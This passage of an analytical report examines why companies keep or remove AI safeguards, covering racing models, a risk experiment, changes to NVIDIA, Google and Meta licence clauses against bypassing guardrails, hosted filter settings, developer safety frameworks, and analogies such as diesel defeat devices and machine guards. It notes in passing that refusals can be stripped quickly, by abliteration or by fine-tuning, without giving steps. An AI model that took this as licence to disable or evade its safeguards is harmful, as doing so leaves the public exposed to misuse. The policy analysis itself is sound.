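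These rules give each player a strong temptation to choose Unsafe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize and can expect about 99 units after allowing for the risk. But if both choose Unsafe throughout, each can expect about 7 units.

The main analysis covered 338 participants in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. They chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60%, and 56.4% when it was 90%. The data did not support two predictions the researchers had made before the experiment: that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that a participant's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The researchers added the 10% group later.

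The clearest of the other patterns was imitation. In the most detailed analysis, a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe rose by about 84% if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. A participant who would otherwise have had an even chance of choosing either option would then have a 65% chance of choosing Unsafe.

Fernández Domingos and Han also conclude that participants who fell behind chose Unsafe more often. In the same analysis, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34%, which was barely statistically significant ($p = 0.048$). When they left out each participant's first choice, the increase was 27% and no longer significant ($p = 0.113$).

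Both figures apply only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. For participants who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is slightly in the opposite direction. A simpler analysis that averaged over these situations did not find that players who were behind took more risks. The effect of position is hard to separate from that of habit, because people who often choose Unsafe get ahead by doing so. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people copy a rival's risky behaviour than that falling behind makes them take risks.

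Imitation matters for detachable safeguards because when one company drops a safeguard, a rival can do the same within hours. Unlike the participants, real companies have lawyers, reputations and far more than £2 at stake. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the results can't show whether people would be more careful if strangers could get hurt, or less careful because they would not bear the loss themselves.

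### How large the effect could be

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, numerically analyzes a race among three labs in which a catastrophe at one ruins all of them. Each lab decides how much of its computing to spend on making models more capable. Slower progress gives safety research more time, but a lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

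Gan asks how much a month's delay would have to reduce the danger before a lab accepted it. For labs that cooperate, the answer is the rate $r$ at which they discount future profits, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month. For each of $N$ competing labs, it is

$$N r + \kappa (N - 1)\pi,$$

where $\pi$ is the prize's share of the industry's total value and $\kappa$ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning. The first term contains $N$ because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates, just as the firms do in the model of Jensen and colleagues. With three labs, the first term is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%. A competing lab therefore demands about 33 times as large a safety gain as cooperating labs would before it agrees to wait a month.

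| Situation | Computing spent on capability research | Duration | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab slows down alone | 0.06% for that lab, 35% for its rivals | Differs by lab | 57% |
| Labs decide separately, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| All labs follow a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures describe a scenario, not a forecast. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing on capability research and set $\kappa$ to match, so the model can't show that real competition is this strong. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the common rule reduces it to 3.8%. Competition still makes catastrophe more than six times as likely, but the difference is about 21 percentage points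 instead of 69.

The common rule is also not the best outcome for the public, because it maximises the labs' combined payoff without counting everyone else's losses. A rule that counted them might be stricter.

Gan's results also suggest that racing reduces the benefit of a better safeguard. In the model, if safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept their pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs would speed up because the danger was lower, so the chance would fall only to 66%. Across several such improvements, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. Most of the benefit remains, so this is not a reason to reject better safeguards. However, the model covers safety research in general, and a safeguard against one narrow kind of misuse might have little effect on the labs' pace.

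### Whether customers reward safety

Jensen and colleagues allow for the opposing view, that competition makes AI safer because customers avoid dangerous products. Their example is self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless the cars were both capable and safe. In such a market $\theta$ is low or even negative, and a company that neglects safety falls behind.

In Tsoy's model, competing companies generally invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profit, because part of each company's gain is the others' loss. For example, several travel agencies might use a chatbot that sometimes gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Each mistake loses the agency money or damages its reputation, so an agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take customers from the others. With three agencies selling moderately similar trips ($\gamma = 0.5$ on Tsoy's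 scale from 0 to 1), Tsoy's formulas imply that a given reduction in the cost of accidents is worth about 1.7 times as much to the agency making it as to the industry as a whole.

In this model, adding competitors can lower total investment in safety, because competition also reduces profits, which gives each firm less reason to invest. The developer may invest too little as well, because the specialists keep some of the benefit of its work.

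Tsoy assumes the firm using the AI model pays for its accidents, and explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. Tsoy's analysis therefore covers safeguards with a high $b$, such as one that stops a travel agency's chatbot from inventing refund rights, but not one that blocks weapons advice.

Anthropic is the best-known commercial example. Time's *Inside Anthropic* describes the company's strategy as a bet that safety can win in the market. Kahn reports in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* that the focus on safety has helped the company attract large business customers. According to Fortune (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that this focus assures corporate buyers that its models are less risky than competitors'.

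This is credible evidence that some buyers care about safety, but it doesn't show how much. Anthropic has an interest in making the claim, and its models are also popular for other reasons, such as their skill at programming. A better test would compare sales before and after a provider strengthened or weakened a safeguard without changing the model. Time reports that even Amodei earlier worried that market incentives could undermine safety, and Fortune's *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (2026) describes his difficulty balancing safety against commercial pressure.

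"Safety" can also mean different things to a buyer and to the public. A bank may choose a provider because its model rarely leaks data or makes things up. Gusto and Nuro, the two companies that wanted a better check on their coding agents, were protecting their own systems. These examples don't imply that buyers would pay extra to protect the public.

DALL·E 2's lower adoption and the Hugging Face security team's switch to GLM-5.2 also suggest that customers dislike safeguards that get in their way. In the user study *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), direct refusals consistently produced the most negative reactions, and answers that partly complied produced the least negative. Participants who felt a chatbot had complied also tended to be more satisfied and more willing to use it again.

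The study also suggests that a provider could compete without dropping the safeguard by answering the harmless part of a request and declining the rest. This would lower $f$ and give customers less reason to leave. But even a partial answer about explosives may be dangerous.

Customers notice when a chatbot refuses an ordinary question, but they rarely learn that a guard has stopped someone else from planning an attack. A provider that quietly weakens its weapons guard may therefore please its customers and lose none of them until something goes wrong. Publishing independent tests of both missed harm and false refusals would make this harder to hide. However, the results would affect sales only if buyers cared about them, and a buyer who faces none of the harm may look only at the false refusals.

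## What developers require of their customers

A developer that releases a model's weights can't stop a customer from switching off a safeguard, but it can make keeping the safeguard a condition of the licence. A customer who removes it then loses the right to use the model. This adds to the removal cost $R$ in the decision rule, provided the customer expects the developer to find out and act. Competition discourages such conditions, because a customer who dislikes them can download a rival's model. The chipmaker NVIDIA, which also releases open-weight models, added such a condition, softened it and then left it out of its newer licences.

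### NVIDIA's guardrail clause

NVIDIA's Open Model License, as published in June 2024, had no clause about removing safeguards, though customers could lose their rights under it if they sued someone over patents or copyright in the model. NVIDIA prohibited illegal uses and otherwise only encouraged customers to take reasonable measures against harm.

By 28 April 2025 NVIDIA had added a much stricter rule. Anyone who bypassed, disabled or weakened a safety guardrail in the model automatically lost the right to use the model. Customers also had to follow NVIDIA's "Trustworthy AI" terms, which are on a separate web page. Another NVIDIA licence from the same month, for what the company calls community models, has almost the same wording about guardrails.

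The rule made no exception for a customer who replaced a guardrail with a better one. A customer could also break it by accident, since further training for another purpose can weaken a model's refusals, as training for reasoning did in the *Safety Tax* experiments. But the rule covered only guardrails "contained in the Model", and the licence defines the Model as the weights, software, configuration files and other material that NVIDIA shares under it. That would include refusal training and any filter in the same package. A customer who downloaded a chat model and never installed a separate guard model had not disabled anything, so the rule gave no one a reason to add a guard. It was also unclear whether the rule applied to people who downloaded a copy that someone else had already altered.

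In October 2025 NVIDIA relaxed the rule to let customers remove a guardrail if they had a "substantially similar" one that suited their use. A hospital, for example, could replace a general filter with one that allows frank questions about drug doses. This is more sensible than the April version, because the public is protected as long as some adequate safeguard is running. But NVIDIA didn't define "substantially similar", so a customer with a much weaker filter could claim to have complied.

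NVIDIA's December 2025 licence for its Nemotron language models has no guardrail clause and no reference to the Trustworthy AI terms. Customers lose their rights only if they sue over patents or copyright. NVIDIA also made the licence irrevocable and gave up its earlier right to update the terms, so it would struggle to reimpose a guardrail requirement on people who have already accepted it. NVIDIA's April 2026 Open Model Agreement has nearly the same text.

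The remaining terms mostly protect NVIDIA, which accepts almost no liability and requires customers to cover its losses if a third party brings a claim over how they used the model. This gives customers some reason to keep safeguards that prevent lawsuits, but no reason to keep those that only prevent harm nobody could trace back to them.

### Possible reasons for the change

NVIDIA dropped the guardrail clause gradually. It wrote a licence without the clause in December 2025, but in March 2026 it released a large new model, Nemotron 3 Super, under the October 2025 terms, which still included it. VentureBeat told companies planning to use the model that the clause was one of two "critical termination triggers" to watch. NVIDIA later moved Super to the December licence.

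In *Nvidia updated the Nemotron Super 3 122B A12B license*, a post on a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers, the user __JockY__ welcomed the end of the "rug-pull clauses", presumably terms that let NVIDIA take back a model people had come to rely on. Most of the post is an AI-written comparison of the licences, so it is weak evidence of what users in general thought. But the worry is reasonable even for a business that does not want to remove a safeguard, because it could build a product on a model and then lose the product in a dispute with NVIDIA about what counts as "substantially similar".

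NVIDIA wrote a licence without the clause before Super came out, so complaints about Super can't explain why it did so. They might explain why the company later moved Super to that licence, but NVIDIA does not appear to have given a reason.

In May 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that supports open-source software, announced that NVIDIA would use a standard licence called OpenMDW-1.1 for future releases in four model families, including Nemotron. Kari Briski, a vice president at NVIDIA, explained that the company wanted "a simpler, more consistent standard for open models". The announcement does not mention guardrails. OpenMDW-1.1 only requires customers to keep the licence and its notices with the model, according to *For Approval*, a request for the Open Source Initiative to certify it as an open-source licence.

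NVIDIA's licensing was complicated. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) counts at least six licence labels on its Nemotron models and notes that the company's own pages name three different licences for one document-reading model. Several models only link to terms on another website, where the terms can change without any record in the model's files. A customer who can't tell which licence applies is unlikely to follow its safety conditions. But NVIDIA could have solved this with one simple licence that included the guardrail clause, so a wish for simplicity doesn't fully explain why it left the clause out.

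The company's business may explain more. Bryan Catanzaro, who helps lead the Nemotron project, said in Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro* that releasing open models is a business decision, not charity. NVIDIA learns from the work what future chips need to do, and it can sell more chips whenever AI use grows. A condition that puts customers off therefore hurts NVIDIA, while much of the harm it might prevent would fall on strangers. Customers also had an easy alternative in gpt-oss-120b, which VentureBeat compared with Super. OpenAI released it under Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence with no guardrail clause.

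This evidence fits the view that competition weakens safety conditions, but it is circumstantial. NVIDIA's lawyers may simply have decided that the clause was too vague to be useful.

Some NVIDIA models still seem to have the clause. The table combines *LLM Info* with a list on NVIDIA's open-source page.

| Models | Licence | Guardrail clause |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | OpenMDW-1.1 | No |
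| Nemotron 3 Nano and Super | Nemotron Open Model License | No |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | Open Model Agreement | No |
| Isaac GR00T (robotics), BioNeMo (biology) and Earth-2 (weather) | Open Model License or Apache 2.0 | Only under the Open Model License |

Super and Ultra, which both lack the clause, received 65 million and 52 million calls in 30 days on NVIDIA's own hosted service. Safeguards in the biology models could matter a great deal to third parties, but the clause protects only the guardrails a model already contains, and a specialised scientific model may have few.

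### The filters that Black Forest Labs requires

Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image generators, goes further than NVIDIA ever did. Its *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* requires users either to run a content filter or to have images reviewed for unlawful or infringing content before sharing them. Users can choose their own filter or use one the company supplies. The licence ends automatically if they break any of its terms.

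This requires users to have a safeguard, so it also applies to someone who downloads the model without a filter. NVIDIA's clause did not cover that case. Allowing either a filter or a review also suits different users. A website that makes thousands of images an hour needs a filter, while an illustrator who makes three a day can look at each one.

Businesses that pay to use FLUX on their own servers have the same choice under Black Forest Labs' *FLUX [dev] Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2025). Black Forest Labs can also require them to use a particular filter and pay for any changes needed to make it work. Customers must report how many images they generate, or install tracking software if the company asks. If the licence ends, they must delete the model and every version they made from it.

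Black Forest Labs has more control under these terms than NVIDIA has, because it knows who its paying customers are. But it can't tell from a count of images whether the customer had a filter on. Cutting off a paying customer would also cost the company money, which gives it a reason to overlook a breach.

The duty covers "unlawful or infringing" images, which are the most likely to lead to a lawsuit against the customer or Black Forest Labs. Images that are harmful but legal fall outside it. Customers must also cover the company's losses from claims over their filters, including claims that arise from failing to install one. The filter therefore benefits the developer itself, which may be why Black Forest Labs insists on it in a competitive market.

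### The effect of a clause that nobody enforces

Neither company appears to have publicly enforced its clause. They may have done so privately, for instance by writing to a customer, but there are good reasons to expect little enforcement.

A licence may end "automatically" when the customer breaches it, but the customer's copy of the model keeps working. The developer has to find out about the breach, which is difficult when the model runs on someone else's computers. It then has to persuade the customer to stop or take the customer to court, where the outcome would be uncertain because lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects model weights.

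Altered models on public websites are much easier to find, because uploaders often advertise in the name that the model doesn't refuse. A developer could ask Hugging Face to take them down, but thousands are still there, which suggests that developers rarely ask or rarely succeed.

The decision rule can show how much enforcement a clause would need. Suppose that a company without a guard has a chance $q$ of losing its licence each month, and that losing it would cost $L$. Leaving aside the small one-off cost of removal, the company should keep the guard if

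$$qL > c + f - b.$$

The cheaper guard in the earlier example cost the company $700 a month in computing and false refusals and brought it no benefit. If replacing the main model would cost $50,000, the clause gives the company a financial reason to keep the guard only if the chance of losing the licence is above 1.4% a month. If a similar model is available and switching costs $5,000, the chance must be above 14% a month. A rival can therefore weaken a developer's clause by offering a similar model under a permissive licence.

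Licence clauses still influence some customers. A bank's lawyers will read the licence and may insist on compliance even if the risk of a lawsuit is tiny. But a bank is also likely to want safeguards anyway, so the clause probably has the most effect on customers who would be likely to use safeguards without it.

### Google's and Meta's licences

Google's terms have also become looser. Gemma 3, its 2025 family of open-weight models, came with a policy that prohibited attempts to bypass safety filters. Google released the next generation, Gemma 4, in April 2026 under the Apache 2.0 license, without that condition.

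The older terms still apply to models that other developers built from Gemma 3, including NVIDIA's guard model, Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety. A customer who installs the guard must accept Google's rules on prohibited uses as well as OpenMDW-1.1, while a customer who runs Nemotron 3 Ultra without a guard must accept only OpenMDW-1.1. The extra rules are unlikely to trouble most businesses, but a cautious legal department has one more thing to check before it approves the guard.

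Meta, by contrast, made its licence terms stricter as safety measures became easier to remove. With Llama 3.2 in September 2024, it added a rule against intentionally removing a model's safety measures, and it kept the rule for Llama 3.3 and Llama 4. Financial Times reporters removed Llama 3.3's refusals in less than ten minutes.

### Filters on hosted services

A company that hosts its own model doesn't need a licence clause to keep a filter on, because it controls the software. It can still let customers switch the filter off, and Google and Microsoft have made different choices about this.

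Google's Gemini API, the service through which developers add Gemini models to their products, has adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. In September 2024 Google stopped applying these filters by default to newly released models, saying that developers could then choose the settings that best suited their product. Any developer can turn the filters on or off with a setting in the request. Some protections are always on for everyone, such as blocks on content that endangers children, and the models may also refuse requests because of their training.

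Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which offers OpenAI's models to businesses, had filters on by default in 2025. They checked prompts and answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and blocked anything of medium severity or higher. Customers could make the filters stricter, or loosen them to block only the most severe content, but they needed Microsoft's approval to switch them off. Microsoft had also added a default check for jailbreaks.

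Requiring approval is a useful compromise. A company that moderates social media has to feed hateful posts to a model, so it has a legitimate reason to remove the filter and can explain this on a form. A customer who just finds the filter slightly annoying may not bother to apply, because the form raises $R$ from a few seconds' work to an application that Microsoft might reject.

The two services compete for some of the same customers, so competition has not forced every host to drop its default filters. Microsoft sells mainly to businesses, which may want a filter to protect their reputations or may prefer not to set one up themselves. Neither company appears to have published the share of customers who use each setting. Those figures would show how many developers turn a filter on when it is off by default, and how many ask to turn it off when it is on.

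### Promises about a developer's own models

Developers also publish rules for themselves, which set out what protection a model must have before they release it. Unlike a software guard, which keeps blocking requests until someone switches it off, these promises work only if the company's managers follow them when doing so becomes expensive, and the company can rewrite them.

In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI promises strong safeguards for models that could help cause severe harm, for example by helping a novice make a biological weapon. But the framework explicitly allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer releases a model this dangerous without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that the danger to the world has then already risen, and that its own safeguards can do less about it because people refused by its model can use the other one.

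Under its own conditions, OpenAI would first confirm that the risk had really changed, and it would announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would have to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

The argument is partly right, because a safeguard that blocks information available elsewhere prevents less harm than one that blocks something unique. But people who want to misuse a model don't all switch to the most dangerous one available, particularly if it is expensive or hard to run, so a second model without safeguards would still add some risk. The promise to stay stricter than the rival is also weak when the rival has almost no safeguards. If several developers adopted the same exception, one careless release could allow all of them to lower their standards.

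In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to stop training more capable models if it didn't have adequate safety measures ready for them. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to do this unilaterally, arguing that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It now separates the steps it will take alone from those it thinks the whole industry should take together, and it publishes regular reports on the risks from its models.

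Gan's model of racing labs gives this reasoning some support. In the model, one lab slowing down alone reduced the danger, but far less than a rule that all the labs followed. However, every developer can make the same argument, citing the others as its reason for not stopping, and a company that believes it is the most careful has a convenient reason to continue.

The decision did not switch off any of Anthropic's safeguards. Four months later, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models had. The company had a commercial reason to keep those safeguards strict, but a pause would have left it with no new model to sell while its competitors had one.

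## Removable safety devices in other industries

Companies have offered AI guards for only a few years, so there is little evidence of how long customers keep them. Other industries have a longer record with removable safety devices. In the five cases below, the product works without the device, and someone has measured or estimated how many people used the device or went without it. Failures attract more investigation than successes, so the cases are not a random sample.

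### Emission controls on diesel pickups

Modern diesel pickups have filters and catalysts that clean their exhaust. US law prohibits owners from removing them, but many do, using altered engine software that companies sell illegally. Sellers usually lock each copy to one truck, so the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could use sales records to estimate how many trucks had their emissions controls removed.

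EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) estimates that emissions controls were removed from 557,478 diesel pickups between 2009 and 2019, about 15% of those built with the controls. Sales records confirmed 352,109 (9%), and the agency extrapolated the rest from incomplete records. The EPA does not present this as a national rate. It had no sales data for 12 other tampering products, and it did not count trucks whose owners had altered the software but kept the hardware.

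In EPA tests, a truck without any controls emitted 30 to 300 times as much nitrogen oxide as an intact one. The agency calculates that it would take more than 9 million intact trucks to pollute as much as the stripped ones do, although only about 3.8 million trucks with controls were registered in 2016. The 15% of owners who removed the controls therefore cause far more of this pollution than the other 85%.

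According to the EPA, some truck owners remove emissions controls to avoid the cost and time of maintenance, while others want more power or better fuel economy. About half of the removals happen within three years of the truck's manufacture. This fits the decision rule, since an owner who removes the controls early has longer to recover the cost, but it could also reflect a fashion for customising new trucks.

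Removal can be expensive. Reichley (2026), in *Enforcement rollback, Trump pardons for diesel ‘defeat devices’ raise pollution concern*, describes a business that charged up to $4,500 per truck to disable monitoring software and took in $4.3 million over two years.

The government mostly pursues the sellers. National Law Review's *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering* (2026) counts 189 completed cases in fiscal years 2020 to 2023, with penalties averaging over $320,000. CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating* reports that the Justice Department told prosecutors in January 2026 to drop such criminal cases. In July, President Trump pardoned nine people convicted of these crimes. Only 17 of the 189 cases were criminal, and civil enforcement continues, so these changes may have little effect on removals.

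Some diesel engines slow down when their emission controls run out of a fluid they need, so owners have a private reason to refill it. In July 2026 the EPA proposed to end this slowdown. NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), written with seven other groups that oppose the change, estimates that if 2% of heavy vehicles ran without the fluid, heavy-vehicle nitrogen oxide emissions between 2027 and 2055 could rise by as much as 38%. The 2% is an assumption, but the calculation shows that a small share of owners could greatly increase emissions.

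### Guards on industrial machines

Many factory machines have a guard that stops the moving parts when a worker opens it. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) describes a survey in which about 1,000 people, most of them safety experts, estimated how often German metalworking firms bypassed such devices. The researchers also collected details of about 200 machines.

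The full report, put online by the German accident insurers' association DGUV, gives an average estimate of just under 37% of safety devices defeated permanently or some of the time. The firms' own safety specialists put the figure at just under a third. Both figures are opinions, because the researchers considered a full count of some 133,000 firms too expensive. When they asked why devices were defeated, 43% of the answers were about saving time or producing more.

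According to a press release from DGUV, most of the machines were recent and carried the CE mark, which signals that a product meets European safety rules. Old equipment was therefore not the main problem. Some suppliers even explained how to defeat the guards and provided the tools. Suppliers have an incentive to help because they want satisfied customers and do not suffer the injuries themselves.

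For DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, 839 people answered a similar survey between 2020 and 2022. They estimated that 27.2% of machines had defeated safeguards, 10% of them permanently. The drop from 37% is not clear evidence of progress, because the new survey covered more industries and asked about machines instead of individual devices. In wood and metalworking firms, the new estimate was 39.6%.

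### The seat-belt interlock

US cars of the late 1960s had seat belts, but few people wore them. The National Academies' *Buckling Up* (2004) reports that only 1% to 6% of drivers of cars from model years 1968 to 1971 used both the lap and shoulder belts. The government therefore required an interlock in 1974 models. According to the same report, the engine would not start unless the people in the front seats had fastened their belts after sitting down, so leaving a belt permanently buckled did not defeat the interlock. The regulator had done little testing before introducing the system.

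Belt use rose sharply. In March 1974 the regulator estimated correct use in new cars at 60% or less, and it expected this figure to fall as more drivers learned they could disable the interlock. Drivers were also angry, and Congress ended the requirement that October. A later survey described by Automotive Fleet found belt use of 29.2% in 1974 models and 21.1% in 1976 models, which never had the interlock. The surveys may have counted belt use differently, but most of the gain seems to have disappeared.

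According to Marist Poll, the regulator blamed the opposition partly on low belt use, with only 11% to 14% of Americans wearing belts at the time. The interlock therefore required a new habit from most drivers on every trip. It was replaced by a warning light and chime lasting four to eight seconds. The interlock's unpopularity had led to the 1974 law, which, according to the National Academies, still prevented the regulator from requiring anything stronger thirty years later.

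### The alert on the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has two sensors that measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. Boeing intended every 737 MAX to have an alert that warned pilots when the sensors disagreed. By mistake, the software turned the alert on only in aircraft with an optional display of the sensor readings, which cost airlines extra.

Only about a fifth of buyers chose the display, according to Aviation Today's *Boeing Knew the AOA Disagree Alert on the 737 MAX Didn’t Work* (2019). The rest, including Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines, which each lost an aircraft in a fatal crash, had no working alert. Boeing's engineers found the mistake in 2017, but AIN (2019) reports that the company told the US aviation regulator only after the first crash.

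Boeing said the alert was not necessary for safe flight, and whether it would have prevented either accident cannot be determined from these figures. After the second crash, the company promised to make the alert work on every new MAX, even without the paid display, according to Runway Girl Network's *Press Statement*.

No airline removed the alert, so the case is weak evidence of whether buyers would keep a safeguard they already had. But it shows that a safeguard tied to a paid extra can be missing from most products without buyers realising.

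### Two-step verification at Google

Two-step verification protects an online account by asking for both a password and a second proof of identity, such as a tap on the owner's phone. Google made it free for all accounts in 2011. Seven years later, fewer than 10% of active accounts used it, as CyberScoop's *Less than 10 percent of Google users turn on two-factor authentication* reports. A Google engineer said the company had not turned it on for everyone for fear that the inconvenience would drive users away.

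In 2021 Google began automatically enrolling people in two-step verification (2SV). It started with accounts that already had a suitable backup method (Mardini and Kim, 2021, *Making sign-in safer and more convenient*), to reduce the risk of locking people out. *Making you safer with 2SV* (Kim, 2022) reports that Google had enrolled over 150 million people by February 2022 and that half as many of their accounts were compromised as before. This before-and-after comparison had no control group, so other security improvements may explain part of the drop.

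By October 2024, Google had enrolled over 400 million accounts, probably no more than about a fifth of the total, since billions of people use its products. Google has also said that more than 70% of regularly used accounts benefit from a second check, but *The past, present and future of authentication* explains that this figure refers to checks on suspicious sign-ins. Google does not appear to have published how many of the people it enrolled later switched the feature off.

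### What predicts removal

| Device | Cost of keeping it | Ease of removal | Who bears the harm | Who checks | Measured removal or use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel emission controls | Maintenance, fuel and some power | Needs illegal software; one firm charged up to $4,500 | Mostly the public | The EPA, mainly by investigating sellers | About 15% of trucks stripped (9% confirmed) |
| Machine guards | Slower work | Often possible with ordinary tools | Mostly workers | Managers and insurers' inspectors | About 37% of devices defeated at times (2006 estimate) |
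| Seat-belt interlock | A few seconds per trip | Owners could disable it | Mostly people in the car | Government surveys counted belt use | Belt use up to 60% in early 1974, later 29% in the same model year |
| 737 MAX alert | A fee for the linked display | Off by mistake unless the airline bought the display | Passengers and crew | The aviation regulator, which Boeing told late | Missing for about 80% of buyers |
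| Google's two-step verification | Free; an extra step on new devices | A change of settings | Mostly the account owner | Google, which controls sign-in | Under 10% in 2018; over 400 million enrolled automatically by 2024 |

The percentages measure different things, so they cannot rank the devices. They are still useful for testing explanations.

Price is a minor reason people remove safety devices. Two-step verification was free for ten years, and most people ignored it. Once a factory has bought a guard, leaving it in place takes time but no more money. Some truck owners paid thousands of dollars to remove equipment they already had. The fee for Boeing's display probably did deter buyers, but the alert wasn't what they were trying to avoid paying for.

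Inconvenience fits more of the evidence. In the later German survey, 45.4% of respondents said that workers often or permanently defeated movable guards, but only 14.9% said the same of devices such as light barriers, which stop the machine when someone reaches into a beam. DGUV attributes the difference to these devices getting in the way less, though they may also be harder to defeat. Respondents most often said that people defeat safeguards for troubleshooting (63.3%). Workers need to see the machine moving during this work, and some manufacturers provide no safe way to do so.

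Factory workers and drivers disabled devices that protected their own bodies, so people do not remove only the devices that protect others. Removal may still be more likely when the device mainly protects other people. A truck owner gains almost nothing personally from cleaner exhaust, so even a modest gain in engine power can be reason enough to remove emissions controls. Measuring this effect would require comparing two equally annoying devices that protected different people, and none of the five cases provides that comparison.

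Stronger enforcement is associated with fewer defeated safeguards, but it does not eliminate them. In German firms where managers tolerated defeating safeguards, respondents said that workers had done so on 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% in other firms. Defeated safeguards had caused accidents in 36.8% of the tolerant firms and 17.9% of the others. Tolerance is not necessarily the cause, since machines that are awkward to use may lead workers to defeat safeguards and managers to tolerate it.

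The EPA's estimates vary far more, with 1.8% of all diesel pickups in California and 18.6% in North Dakota. Stricter inspection in California could plausibly explain the difference, but the EPA gives no reason. The state figures also rest on customer lists from 18 enforcement cases, which may not be typical.

The German survey also goes against the decision rule's prediction that large operators are the most likely to remove a safeguard with little private benefit. Respondents estimated that 37.1% of machines had defeated safeguards in firms with fewer than 50 employees, compared with 23.1% in large firms. Large firms were more likely to consider the problem when buying machines, and their managers were less likely to tolerate it. A large AI host may similarly have compliance staff who insist on safeguards.

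Defaults strongly affect who starts out with a safeguard. Google's default gave two-step verification to hundreds of millions of people who had not turned it on themselves, while Boeing's mistake left most airlines without an alert they were supposed to have. But a default does not keep an annoying safeguard in use for long, as the interlock shows. Google limited the inconvenience by asking for the second step only on new devices. Anthropic also reduced interruptions when it changed Claude Code's default, so neither case shows what a default can achieve alone.

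### Where the comparison with AI fails

The most important difference between trucks and open-weight models is that an altered model can be copied at no cost. Sellers of software used to remove a truck's emissions controls lock each copy to one truck, so every owner has to buy their own. With an open-weight model, only the first person has to remove the safeguards, and everyone else can download the result. Models altered with a single removal tool have been downloaded 13 million times, which is over 20 times the number of trucks in the EPA's estimate.

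Copying also weakens enforcement. The EPA could investigate companies that charged for their products and kept sales records. Someone who uploads an altered model for free may have no customers or invoices, and no business to fine.

AI safeguards are also harder to inspect. A mechanic can see that a truck's filter is missing, and an insurer's inspector can find a safety guard that no longer stops a machine. Removing a guard model from a private computer leaves no such trace. Outsiders can send test requests to check whether a public service has a guard model, but the operator can still switch it off afterwards. Even with trucks, the EPA found it extremely difficult to estimate how often owners tampered with them.

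These problems are much smaller on a hosted service, where the company controls the software as Google controls sign-in. The company can turn a safeguard on for millions of users at once and see who turns it off. It can also make the safeguard compulsory, as Google decided to do with multi-factor authentication for its cloud customers during 2025 (Upadhyay, 2024, *Mandatory MFA is coming to Google Cloud*). Google's success is therefore a better guide to hosted AI than to models people download.

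Every truck without emission controls pollutes whenever someone drives it, so the damage grows with the number of such trucks. Most people who run a chatbot without a guard harm no one, but a single user with a dangerous plan could harm thousands. For AI, a 15% removal rate could therefore be almost harmless or disastrous, depending on who removes the guard.

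## Ways to make safeguards last

Under the decision rule, a company gains from removing a guard when $T(c + f - b) > R$. Anyone who wants the guard to stay can raise the removal cost $R$, raise the private benefit $b$, or lower $c + f$, the guard's cost in computing and false refusals. Hosting, tamper-resistant training, platform bans and most relevant laws raise $R$. Liability and insurance raise $b$.

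### Keeping the model on the developer's server

If a developer never releases the weights, customers send their requests to its server and can't access the safeguards there. The developer can then use safeguards that need access to the model's internal computations, such as Anthropic's probe, and can repair a weak safeguard for every customer at once.

Customers who use a hosted model give up privacy because the provider receives their data. They also depend on the provider's rules and prices, and on its willingness to keep offering the model. This dependence is greatest outside the richest countries. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count of only 39 countries with public cloud regions, of which 30 offer the graphics processors that AI models need. A hospital in another country may have to send patient records abroad to use a hosted model, but it could run a small open-weight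 model on its own machines.

Hosting a model gives the host control over its safeguards but doesn't make the host keep them. Abliteration.ai, for example, also runs its models on its own servers. A host can also lose protection by accident if it lets customers train their own version of its model. Gomes describes a 2024 study in which further training weakened the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the researchers could reach only through OpenAI's service. A host that sells this kind of customisation therefore has to check what customers train on, or keep a separate guard running afterwards.

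The biggest weakness is that customers can switch to an open-weight model of similar ability. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. Tech Against Terrorism has since found that some models without refusals are only months behind the frontier, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

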